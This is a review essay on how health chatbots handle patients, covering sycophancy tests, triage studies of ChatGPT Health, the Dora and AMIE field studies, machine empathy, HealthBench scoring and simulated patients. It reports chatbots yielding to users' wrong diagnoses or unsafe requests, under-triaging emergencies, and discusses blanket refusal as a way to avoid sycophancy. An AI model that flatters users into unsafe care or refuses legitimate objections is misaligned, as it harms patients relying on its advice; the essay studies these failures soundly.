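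The comparison is limited because a doctor knows about the incentive and can choose to accept a bad rating, whereas training on approval changes how a chatbot behaves before any patient uses it. Neither incentive makes giving in inevitable. Parents in the previous section were just as satisfied when their child didn't get an antibiotic, and two models in SycoEval-EM never gave in even though they were instructed to be empathetic. Peng and colleagues did not measure how well those two models communicated, so the models may have been firm without being kind.

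### When friends are not worried

Pressure can also come from people outside the conversation. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to an emergency department visit. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. Heise's news report on the study, *ChatGPT Health*, describes the playing down as a passing remark that friends were not worried.

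In half of the cases, doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels of care. In these borderline cases, the remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Many of the shifts were probably between two acceptable levels, since 96% of all answers to these cases stayed within the range doctors accepted. In cases where the only right answer was care within two days or sooner, the remark made no reliable difference.

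News coverage focused on another result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma. It missed none of the emergencies in another 128 answers, which covered four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. But it recommended too much urgency for milder cases, suggesting a doctor for 65% of those that patients could safely monitor at home.

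The asthma answers are still worrying. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' own institution, reports that the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in one case but advised waiting. In one answer, the chatbot described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although four doses from a rescue inhaler had brought only partial relief.

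The format of the test also affected the emergency figure. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic versions of the cases. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of emergency answers with the original prompt, but in 50% when the case was in everyday language and the model could answer freely. Every answer in that 50% advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed some of these answers considered the advice safe.

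The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice. The result about the friends' remark is more reliable because both sets of answers used the same format. A chatbot can take account of what a friend has observed, such as that the patient seems confused, but whether the friend is worried is much weaker evidence about the illness.

### When the patient is right

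A chatbot can avoid sycophancy by refusing everyone, but this fails patients who have good reason to object. Every simulated patient in SycoEval-EM and MedPRESS was wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The judges in SycoEval-EM found almost no dismissive refusals, but they saw only refusals of unjustified requests.

In the test by Manoranjan and colleagues, some patients claimed that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. Models accepted these patients' wrong diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 13% to 22% for patients who argued in other ways. But real patients with rare diseases often do wait years for a diagnosis and learn to argue for themselves, so a model trained to distrust such stories could dismiss them again.

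When users disagree with a chatbot, they may be trying to correct a mistake, as Paruchuri and colleagues point out. In the Oxford trial described earlier, users often left out important symptoms, so a chatbot's first assessment may well be incomplete. If a user writes "that doesn't sound right", the chatbot should ask what doesn't fit before repeating or changing its answer.

Some people are also less likely to object. Stivers and Tate report that African American parents in one study never resisted a doctor's recommendation against antibiotics, while some parents in every other group did. That is only one study, but if a chatbot reconsiders its advice only when users object, people who object less will get less careful answers.

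### How far to defer

How far a chatbot should defer to a user depends on what the user claims. Patients know what they feel, what has happened to them and what matters to them. A chatbot has no grounds for telling someone that their pain is milder than they describe, or that they should care more about living longer than about staying at home. It can ask about details that seem inconsistent, since people forget dates and mix up medicines, but the user's account is usually the best evidence it has.

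This authority covers events but not necessarily their causes. Someone who writes "antibiotics cured my last cold" knows that they took the pills and got better, but not that the pills were the reason, because most colds clear up anyway. Many models in MedPRESS may have failed to separate the two when users argued from personal experience. A chatbot can accept the user's account of what happened and still explain why that account doesn't support their conclusion about the cause.

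When a user offers a candidate diagnosis, the chatbot should ask about the symptoms that would make it more or less likely, then tell the user how well it fits. The user may have noticed a pattern that the chatbot missed, or may be afraid of a disease that runs in the family. According to Stivers and Tate, doctors most often respond to patients' own explanations by confirming them, though cautiously. A chatbot should be equally willing to confirm an explanation, but only when the user's answers support it.

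A chatbot should decline a request that goes against clear evidence, explain why and offer something that addresses the same need. Someone who wants a CT scan for a migraine may need pain relief, or may need to hear which symptoms would suggest a tumour and that they have none. The reply also has to leave out what the chatbot has declined to provide, unlike the one that gave the parent both a warning and instructions.

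Adults have the right to make bad decisions about their own bodies, and a chatbot can respect that right without misrepresenting the evidence. It can't stop anyone from paying for a private scan, and it should answer questions about what the scan involves.

A good doctor would not prescribe on the fifth request a treatment that was unsafe on the first, unless something new had come up. A chatbot should likewise hold its position, even if that may seem stubborn. It should change its advice if it learns of a new symptom, a fact it had missed or a preference it hadn't known about, or if the user makes a better argument. If the user only repeats the request, the chatbot should find out what they are worried about.

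### A bad back and someone else's tablets

A hypothetical 45-year-old man writes that his lower back has hurt since he moved a fridge three days ago. He is sure it isn't a pulled muscle, because he has had those before and this pain shoots down his leg. He thinks he has slipped a disc. His wife has some oxycodone, an opioid, left over from an operation, and he asks, "It's fine if I take that, isn't it?"

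The chatbot accepts his description of the pain and doesn't tell him that most back pain is muscular. To investigate the disc, it asks about weakness or numbness in his legs, numbness around his genitals or bottom, trouble with his bladder or bowels, fever and any history of cancer. He has none of these, so it replies:

"You may well be right about the disc. Pain that shoots down the leg often comes from an irritated nerve, and a slipped disc is a common cause. It usually improves over a few weeks without a scan. I'd advise against your wife's oxycodone, because it can slow your breathing and cause dependence, and nobody has checked that it's safe for you. Heat and gentle walking can help. Ibuprofen may help too, but I'd avoid it if you've had a stomach ulcer, have kidney or heart problems, or take blood thinners. If you get numbness around your genitals, trouble passing urine or weakness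 in your legs, you need to go to an emergency department straight away."

He replies that he took one of the tablets after a tooth extraction last year and was fine, and that his brother takes them for his back. The chatbot has no reason to doubt either statement, but neither makes the tablets a good treatment for this pain. It tells him so in one sentence and asks, "What's the hardest part at the moment?"

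He replies that he can't sleep and has to drive a van at six in the morning. He also mentions that he had a bleeding ulcer two years ago. The chatbot withdraws its suggestion of ibuprofen and explains that this is because of the ulcer. It suggests lying on his side with a pillow between his knees, and asking a pharmacist or GP today about pain relief that is safe with his ulcer and his driving. It still advises against the oxycodone, which could also make him drowsy at the wheel.

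The chatbot has agreed with the patient about the disc and changed its advice about ibuprofen, but it has not changed its answer on the opioid despite his insistence. If it had only repeated its first reply, the ulcer might never have come up.

### The target

The target below combines the tests of pressure with the division of authority between doctors and patients.

- Situation: a user suggests a diagnosis or treatment, asks a question that assumes one, or disagrees with what the chatbot has advised.
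- Action: the chatbot accepts the user's account of sensations, events and values, and treats claims about causes as open. It asks what would support or weaken a suggested diagnosis, then states how well it fits. It checks the assumption in a leading question before answering the rest. If a request goes against clear evidence, it declines, gives the reason and offers an alternative that meets the same need. If the user disagrees without explaining why, it asks what doesn't fit. It changes its advice only for new information, a better argument or a preference that bears on the choice, and explains what changed.
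- Exceptions: in a possible emergency, neither the user's reluctance nor a friend's reassurance lowers the urgency. If the chatbot notices its own mistake, it corrects it without waiting for the user to object. After it has answered the same request twice and asked about the reason, it keeps further refusals short and suggests a clinician who can give a second opinion.
- Check: the developer writes cases in pairs. In one version the user's belief is wrong, and in the other an extra fact, which the user reveals only if asked, makes it right. Members of the public press equally hard in both, without knowing which version they have. Clinicians count how often the chatbot accepts the wrong belief and how often it rejects the right one, and the developer reports both figures. The developer also runs each case with a neutral question and a leading one, and with and without a remark that friends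 aren't worried, to see whether the advice changes when the medical facts have not.

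## When real patients talk to a machine

In most tests of health chatbots, the patient is a written case, another model or a volunteer playing a part. Researchers have also studied two systems that talked with patients about their own health. Dora telephones people after cataract surgery, and Google's AMIE takes medical histories by text. These studies offer some evidence on whether people respond to a machine as they would to a doctor.

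### How patients answered Dora

Hospitals across the UK already use Dora, a conversational agent that the British start-up Ufonia developed to make routine calls for hospital teams. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) analyses calls from a clinical trial and from user testing. Dora made no diagnoses in the trial calls, and patients still had their usual appointment with a clinician.

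The researchers compared how people responded when earlier and later versions of Dora asked how they were. The later version had a more natural voice, more varied intonation and shorter delays. The figures below come from the excerpts in their paper, ten with the earlier version and seven with the later one.

| | Earlier calls | Later calls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | "good." | "great thank you?" |
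| Patients who thanked Dora | 1 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Tone at the end of the answer | Falling or level | Mostly rising |
| Pause before the answer | 0.5 to 1.8 seconds | 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, in the three excerpts that show it |

One later patient said "I'm absolutely fine thank you" and asked Dora how it was. Another answered, "okay. apart from dry eyes?" That answer is the most useful medically because it adds a symptom. Hazel and colleagues suggest that patients who answer with a falling tone are treating Dora as a device for logging information, while a rising tone leaves the conversation open, as it can between people.

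### Reading empathy from the patient's reply

Hazel and colleagues look for signs of empathy in what the patient says next. A patient who answers "How are you doing today?" with "thank you for asking" has treated the question as a kind enquiry as well as a request for data. The researchers claim only that patients sometimes respond as if the conversation were sociable, not that Dora has or produces empathy. Their evidence comes from the conversation itself, whereas a survey relies on what people remember and choose to report.

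But "fine, thank you" is such a routine reply that people can give it without feeling understood. None of the excerpts shows Dora talking to an upset patient. Calls after cataract surgery are also mostly calm, so they are a poor guide to conversations about cancer or a mental health crisis.

The design can't show why the answers changed, because Ufonia updated the voice, the delays, the language model and its instructions at the same time. Hazel and colleagues chose excerpts to illustrate a pattern, did not report how many calls they had analysed, and included some calls with testers. Four of the six researchers work for Ufonia.

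Dora's question also changed. It asked how the patient was "feeling" in eight of the ten earlier excerpts, but how they were "doing" in all three later excerpts that include the question. Soon after an operation, "feeling" sounds more like a medical question, and "good" is a sufficient answer. The only patient in the earlier excerpts who thanked Dora had been asked how they were "doing".

In a related project, researchers and Ufonia's engineers first studied how human clinicians built rapport and showed empathy in telephone consultations with people who had broken a bone. They then rewrote Dora's instructions to include these practices and began analysing how trial patients responded. Their abstract for a workshop at the University of Surrey doesn't give the number of calls. The preliminary findings suggest that patients respond to particular ways of showing support, but the researchers don't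 yet know whether these work the same way when they come from a machine.

### AMIE's conversations with clinic patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025, with patients who had booked urgent appointments for a single complaint. Each patient went through the same steps, and there was no comparison group. Google announced the journal publication in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

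1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient chatted with AMIE on a computer. AMIE took a history, summarised it and invited corrections, then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.
2. A physician watched the whole chat through screen sharing. The physician had to stop it if anyone was in danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if it might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.
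3. The same physician then talked to the patient and corrected any errors.
4. A different doctor saw the patient as planned, after receiving the transcript and a summary.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 also attended the appointment. The physicians never had to stop a chat. They spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. News reports on the *Lancet* version give higher figures. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one chat with a false statement and five with added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of up to six chats.

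These results are encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in a sample of 100. The researchers also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved differently than they would alone.

### What doctors and patients thought of AMIE

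Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the chat. For the other 44, they said AMIE's material helped them prepare in 75% of cases and probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. They rated one chat "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed a possible cancer in that chat, which made the patient anxious.

A separate panel of physicians read the transcripts and gave AMIE the top mark for empathy in 92 of 98 chats. Patients rated it lower than the panel did on empathy, understanding and addressing their concerns, and looking after their welfare. Their ratings were still mostly good, and most patients would have been happy to use AMIE again. But fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or felt sure it would keep their information confidential. Actors who played patients in Google's earlier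 tests had trusted it more, perhaps because they had no private information at stake.

In an often-cited study of 195 medical questions from Reddit, health professionals rated a chatbot's answers as more empathetic than physicians' answers. This result calls for caution because the people who had asked the questions did not rate the answers. Doctors and patients often disagree about consultations between people, so a professional's view of a transcript can't stand in for the patient's.

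Patients completed the survey rating AMIE after the supervising physician had talked with them and cleared up any mistakes, so some may have given AMIE credit for the physician's help.

The title of Google's announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and doctors. The evidence is mainly interviews with ten doctors, who described patients arriving with their thoughts in order, which left more of the visit for advice. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't chat with AMIE, so the researchers can't tell how much it contributed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

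### Which findings about doctors carry over

Neither study compared what similar patients told a machine and a human in the same role. A finding from the clinic is more likely to apply to chatbots if it depends on what words mean than if it depends on timing, an examination or a continuing relationship.

Findings about timing are the least safe to apply to chatbots. In the first section's example, a pause of 0.8 seconds before an answer suggested a problem. But most of the patients in the earlier Dora excerpts waited a second or more before saying they were "good", and they may only have been checking that Dora had finished. A voice assistant that treated every pause of that length as hesitation would flag a problem in most of its calls.

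AMIE's developers have since tried to restore some of the timing and tone that text loses. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a version that holds live video consultations. Google tested it only in simulated settings, so nobody yet knows how well it would interpret a real patient's face or voice.

People also talk tersely to machines. Hazel and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients gave Dora much shorter and slower answers than they gave clinicians. In another study they cite, callers to a voice assistant for Russian local government services spoke as if they were typing into a search engine. A doctor may suspect something is wrong when a patient in a clinic answers every question with one word. But a chatbot user who types "knee pain stairs" may be frightened, bored or just used to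 search boxes, so the chatbot shouldn't guess which.

Patients may be less reluctant to bother or contradict a machine than a doctor, and some clinic findings depend on that reluctance. In interviews, AMIE's patients described less of the pressure and intimidation they often felt with clinicians. Two people had to leave the study because of concerns they raised in the chat, one pregnancy-related and the other about mental health. The clinic had recorded a different reason for each visit, but they might well have told a doctor too. If users do feel freer to speak, asking about "something else" may add less than it did in the American trial, because users will already have mentioned more.

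A chatbot also lacks what a doctor learns from an examination. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first three did in 75%. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated them about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many also had AMIE's transcript. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, probably because it had less information to rule any out.

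Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that GPs also use knowledge of a patient built up over time. A chatbot without that continuing relationship can't honestly copy some of a doctor's wording. When a doctor says, "Let's try X and see how it goes," the patient can expect someone to find out how it went. A general chatbot that says the same thing is promising a follow-up it can't provide unless it can contact the user again. Dora has less of this problem because it calls on behalf of a hospital team that will see the patient.

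### Does sympathetic wording get people to tell more?

When doctors show empathy, patients tend to ask more questions and express worries more openly, according to research cited in *Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng, Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect with a chatbot by reanalysing conversations from an experiment in mainland China. In that experiment, 48 people discussed hypothetical health problems with a chatbot that showed empathy in words, in visual cues, in both or in neither.

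The problems were general, sensitive (such as small bumps after contact with unclean underwear) or related to mental health. The researchers marked each message in which a participant asked a question, expressed a concern, stated a belief or preference, or gave background that neither the scenario nor the chatbot had called for.

Empathetic wording made participants' messages five or six Chinese characters longer on average. Zheng and colleagues think the extra characters may have been politeness. The wording had no statistically significant effect on any of the four things they marked. The type of problem mattered much more. Participants asked the most questions about the sensitive problem, and expressed the most concern and volunteered the most background about mental health.

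The experiment doesn't settle whether sympathy helps real patients disclose more. People playing a character have no embarrassing secrets of their own to protect, so they have less reluctance for sympathy to reduce. With 48 participants, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to use message length to judge whether a chatbot has made people more open.

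### Whether machine empathy is a mistake in principle

In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025), the philosopher Karola Kreitmair objects to empathetic chatbots even if patients like them. The argument is based on Hegel's idea of recognition. To recognise someone is to freely treat them as a person whose reasons count.

1. Good care usually requires recognition. Kreitmair imagines a woman with chest pain who wants to delay a heart test because her son has just had a baby. Her cardiologist takes this reason seriously and still advises doing the test straight away.
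2. Patients are entitled to expect recognition, because shared decisions and respect for their choices depend on it.
3. Recognition has to be voluntary, conscious and mutual. A chatbot doesn't freely choose its words, has no conscious experience and can't be wronged by an insult.
4. A chatbot can therefore only imitate recognition, so most clinical conversations with one are inadequate.

Kreitmair's main example is Linda, a telephone assistant from the company Hippocratic AI. In a demonstration, Linda asks an actor playing a heart patient about his grandchildren and the breed of his dog before turning to his medicines. A caption reads "Gets to know the patient," but Kreitmair objects that nobody has got to know him.

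One reply is that the important test is whether patients disclose more and fare better. Many people find a chatbot soothing, and some worry less about being judged by one. Kreitmair answers that respect for patients has value beyond its results, so better disclosure would not make up for a lack of respect. On this view, acceptance also means something only when it comes from someone who could have disapproved.

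Kreitmair argues convincingly against replacing nurses with Linda and calling the result a relationship. The argument is weaker against a chatbot that acknowledges someone's fear at two in the morning, when the alternative may be no conversation at all. Kreitmair says staff shortages don't justify inadequate care. Hospitals can respond to that by hiring people, but someone awake and worried can't, and a conversation that falls short of good care can still help them.

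There is little evidence, however, to support the argument that chatbots should show empathy because it helps patients. Zheng and colleagues found no clear gain in disclosure, and none of these studies tested whether an empathetic chatbot left patients healthier than a plain one.

Kreitmair would remove all wording that imitates recognition and use chatbots as information tools alongside clinicians. A less strict rule would still avoid the deception by letting chatbots refer to what users have told them but not claim to have feelings. "I know exactly how you feel" is false when a chatbot writes it. "You mentioned that your mother died of this, so I'll start with how likely it is to run in families" claims no feelings and shows the user that their worry has changed the answer.

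### A lump in the neck

A hypothetical 38-year-old man types "lump neck 3 weeks" into a chatbot, without a greeting, a question or any sign of how he feels.

One chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I understand how frightening it must be." The patient hasn't said he is frightened, and the reply may suggest that he ought to be. The sympathy comes at the wrong moment, as it does in some of the Oxford transcripts.

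Another chatbot first asks whether he has trouble breathing or swallowing. He types "no". It asks about recent infections, fevers, night sweats and weight loss, and he types "no. dad had lymphoma". The chatbot had not asked about his family, so he probably has a reason for mentioning it. It replies:

"With your dad's history, I can see why you'd want this checked. Most neck lumps aren't cancer, but one that has lasted three weeks needs an examination, which I can't do. I'd suggest seeing a GP this week and telling them about your dad. If you have trouble breathing or can't swallow, you need emergency help. Is there something about the lump that worries you most?"

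The chatbot responds to what he has revealed and uses it in its advice. It doesn't treat his short answers as a sign of calm, and its last question lets him say more. It also sends him to someone who can feel the lump and follow up on what they find.

### The target

The target below allows a chatbot to acknowledge emotion but not to claim any. Nobody has tested whether this gets patients to disclose more.

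- Situation: a user who is seeking help with a health problem expresses fear, grief, shame or anger, or volunteers a fact that suggests a worry, such as a parent's illness.
- Action: the chatbot acknowledges it in one short sentence that refers to what the user wrote. It then deals with the worry in the advice itself and gives the user a chance to say more. It does not claim to feel anything, to have been through something similar or to know how the user feels, and it does not ask personal questions just to seem friendly.
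- Exceptions: in an emergency, directions to help come first. If the user has expressed no emotion, the chatbot offers no sympathy and does not take short answers as a sign of mood. If the user wants only facts, it leaves out further acknowledgements. It can acknowledge a fear without agreeing that the fear is justified, a point that matters most for people with health anxiety. If the user mentions self-harm, it helps them reach a person straight away.
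- Check: adults with a health question of their own privately list what they think a doctor should know. Chance decides whether they use a chatbot that acknowledges emotion in this way, one that claims to share it, or one that gives only information. Reviewers who don't know which chatbot wrote the replies count how many listed facts each user disclosed. A month later, the developer asks users whether they got the care they needed and how they are. Users rate the empathy themselves, and the developer reports those ratings separately, because a chatbot could score well on them without learning anything more or helping anyone get better.

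## Turning findings into tests and training for chatbots

The checks in the previous sections need volunteers, clinicians and sometimes weeks of follow-up. Developers release new versions of their models every few months, so they also need tests that a computer can score. One is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 and still uses.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient, another member of the public or a health professional. According to TechRound, a technology news site, each one ends with a question from the user, which the model being tested answers. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a separate rubric (a list of scoring criteria) for each conversation. A reply earns up to 10 points for each criterion it meets, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful.

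Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the score measures the points earned against the maximum possible.

The hypothetical rubric below covers the earlier example of a woman with headaches who asked whether she could take ibuprofen every day. One chatbot sent her a 400-word answer, and the other first asked about warning signs.

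| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Warning signs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names symptoms that need emergency help | +9 | Met | Met |
| Gives a safe dose of ibuprofen | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Asks whether she could be pregnant | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Tells her that daily ibuprofen is safe indefinitely | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

If the long answer had also told her that daily ibuprofen was safe indefinitely, its score would have dropped to 7/20, or 0.35.

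National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, two of which concern conversation most directly. "Context-seeking" covers whether the model asks for missing facts, and "responding under uncertainty" is similar to the five-step scale for expressed doubt described earlier. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that in 2025 models often failed to ask clarifying questions when vital details were missing. A survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), adds that scores fell by a third in the worst case.

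The automatic grader seems consistent enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. But the grader only applies the criteria it is given, so this agreement doesn't show that the criteria measure what helps patients.

### Scores and a successor

Scores reported by OpenAI rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the same models scored 0.0%, 31.6% and 46.2%.

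OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* describes as a test of real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians worked on each rubric. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* listed scores of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its newest models. The users are clinicians who want advice, documents or research, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model talks with patients.

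OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that models now ask for context more reliably. Physicians compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They rated the model's replies higher and found fewer that failed to ask for needed context. But the comparison used written replies, and no patient had to answer the model's questions.

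### What happens after the reply

In the headache example, the chatbot with the lower score then asked about "something else" and learned that the woman's period was late. A test that grades only one reply would end before this exchange. Physicians can write a criterion that gives points for asking a question, but such a test can't show whether the user understands the question or whether the chatbot uses the answer. One chatbot in the Oxford transcripts failed to use the answer it got. A model with only one chance to earn points also scores best by covering everything at once, which can leave the user no obvious place to add anything.

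Researchers have begun to test whole consultations. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a model plays a patient with an agenda of facts to disclose, questions to ask and decisions to make. An item counts as complete only when the patient has taken part and received a real answer, so the chatbot can't complete it just by mentioning the topic. The simulated patient works through the agenda without being prompted, so the test is better at measuring how well a chatbot deals with concerns than whether it can draw them out.

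### A simulated patient based on 2,053 real conversations

A simulated patient's answers determine what a chatbot can find out and how easily, so *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument. According to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the most common faults in simulated patients are sharing too much and behaving too much alike. Any chatbot will seem good at taking a history if the simulated patient volunteers everything.

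In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulated patients in 41 dialogues. They found the vaguer patient more realistic in 46.3% of cases, the other more realistic in 24.4%, and the two comparable in the rest.

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) began with 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots. People varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The researchers then built a simulated patient with four parts that they could set separately. The examples below are hypothetical and describe one man with chest tightness.

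| Part | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical content | Tightness on stairs for two weeks; father had a heart attack at 50 | The same facts |
| Emotional state | Calm | Frightened |
| Conversational strategy | Volunteers his father's heart attack | Mentions it only if asked about his family |
| Communication style | Full sentences | "chest tight stairs" |

Because the parts are separate, a tester can change how the man writes without changing his illness. Matos and colleagues used five personas to test how well four models judged urgency, and clinicians graded 1,164 cases. Communication style could significantly change the result, so a patient who writes in fragments might get different advice from someone else with the same illness. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) similarly gives each of 200 cases five personas and a neutral version while keeping the medical facts fixed.

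Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. The simulated conversations therefore look real to a reader, but simulated patients may not react to a change of wording as real patients do. A reader can find both "no, that's it" and "actually, yes" believable, while a test of wording depends on how often patients give each reply.

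A developer could check this by asking simulated patients about "something else" and "anything else", and comparing how often they say yes to each with how often patients did in the American trial. Rates from real chatbot users would be a better comparison, but nobody has measured them. Until someone does, the Oxford trial is a reason for caution about simulated patients, because language models playing patients did better there than real participants.

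### A test for asking about further concerns

The target from the second section, asking early about "something else", can become a test with five parts.

The trigger is a user describing a health problem, with the same exceptions as in the target, such as emergencies and requests for a single fact.

The right point in the conversation is after any urgent safety question and before the first full answer. A model can probably find this point. In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 divided 439 recorded visits into phases such as history, examination and plan. A reviewer checked 212 of these phases and judged 94.8% correct. The visits were with only four specialists, and typed chats have a less regular order, so a developer would have to repeat the check on chats.

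Raters also need examples of what passes and what fails. In the examples below, a user has written that their knee hurts on the stairs.

| What the chatbot does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving advice, sends only "Is there something else you want to deal with today, new or long-standing?" | Pass, if it deals with the answer | The question comes early and stands alone |
| Gives advice, then writes "Any other questions?" | Fail | It comes late, asks for questions and tilts towards no |
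| Asks about "something else", when the pain began and whether ice helps, all in one message | Fail | The user may answer only one of the questions |
| Asks well, hears that the user has been dizzy, and discusses only the knee | Fail | The chatbot ignores the concern it has drawn out |

The fourth part is agreement between raters. Suppose two people mark the same 100 conversations, each passes 80, and they give the same mark to 90. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 for passes plus 0.2 × 0.2 for fails). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, which is respectable but less impressive than 90%. The developer can use the ten disagreements to clarify the rules, then check whether a grading model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

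The last part is the number of concerns that users listed privately beforehand but that went unaddressed in the conversation. A model can't work this out from the transcript alone. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to infer from visit transcripts how patients had answered surveys about their voice, cough or swallowing, usually completed shortly before the visit. GPT-5 found no direct evidence for 63% of the 2,730 survey items. When it did give a score, it tended to underestimate how bad the patient's symptoms were. Questions about embarrassment or feeling left out were among those that most often couldn't be answered from the transcripts.

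The number of users a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If the question reduced the share of people with an unmet concern from 37% to 8%, as in the American trial, about 30 people per group, each with more than one concern, would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 per group. If a chatbot trained to pass the test leaves as many concerns unaddressed as one that never asks the question, the developer should change the test.

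### Training models to ask better questions

Developers can use the same criteria in training, either by showing a model pairs of better and worse questions or by scoring whole conversations. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used pairs.

1. They divided a "good" question into six qualities, drawing partly on work by Heritage, Maynard and Stivers. The question should be clear, focused, easy for the patient to answer, medically accurate and relevant to the diagnosis, and it should not be leading.
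2. They collected follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. A model rewrote each question to make it better or worse on one quality at a time. The same model then checked the rewritten questions, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs in which it judged that the change had not worked.
3. They trained small versions of Meta's Llama to prefer the better question in each pair, then combined models trained on different qualities.

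The researchers tested the models on 302 multiple-choice cases, in which the models could question a simulated patient before a diagnosis was made. With the larger model asking the questions, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, a 56.6% reduction in errors. When the researchers left out one quality at a time with the smaller model, omitting the rule against leading questions reduced accuracy the most, from 87.8% to 81.8%. This fits the evidence from the clinic that wording a question to favor one answer affects what patients say.

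Another result shows that higher-rated questions don't always lead to better diagnoses. A judging model chose the questions of two versions of the smaller model over the original's 97% to 98% of the time, and those versions led to the right diagnosis 84% to 85% of the time. Another version led to the right diagnosis 87% of the time, though the judge chose its questions over the original's only 65% of the time. Medical experts also liked the questions of one of the two highly rated versions.

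Li and colleagues point out that the simulated patients knew only what people on the forum had originally asked about, so a better question could go unanswered. That may explain the result, but it also means the test can't show whether the highly rated questions would have helped a real patient.

Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a Google model on whole simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. A grading model scored each consultation, and training made the choices that led to higher scores more likely. Before penalties, the score was:

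3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style)

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. Raising communication from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.17 points, while the same improvement in management adds 0.5. When simulated patients were difficult, the trained model missed 31% fewer warning signs than the original. Its score for responding to emotions rose from 2.63 to 3.06 out of 5. Clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 comparisons, but none of the consultations involved real patients.

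The simulated patients' instructions also affect what the model can learn. One patient, Wendi, has swollen lips caused by lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks ago. She may name the drug only if the doctor asks which drug she takes, not if the doctor asks "anything else I should know?" This teaches the model to ask specific questions, which is useful. But the simulated patients bring up their own concerns without being asked, so a model gains little by asking about them and may learn not to ask.

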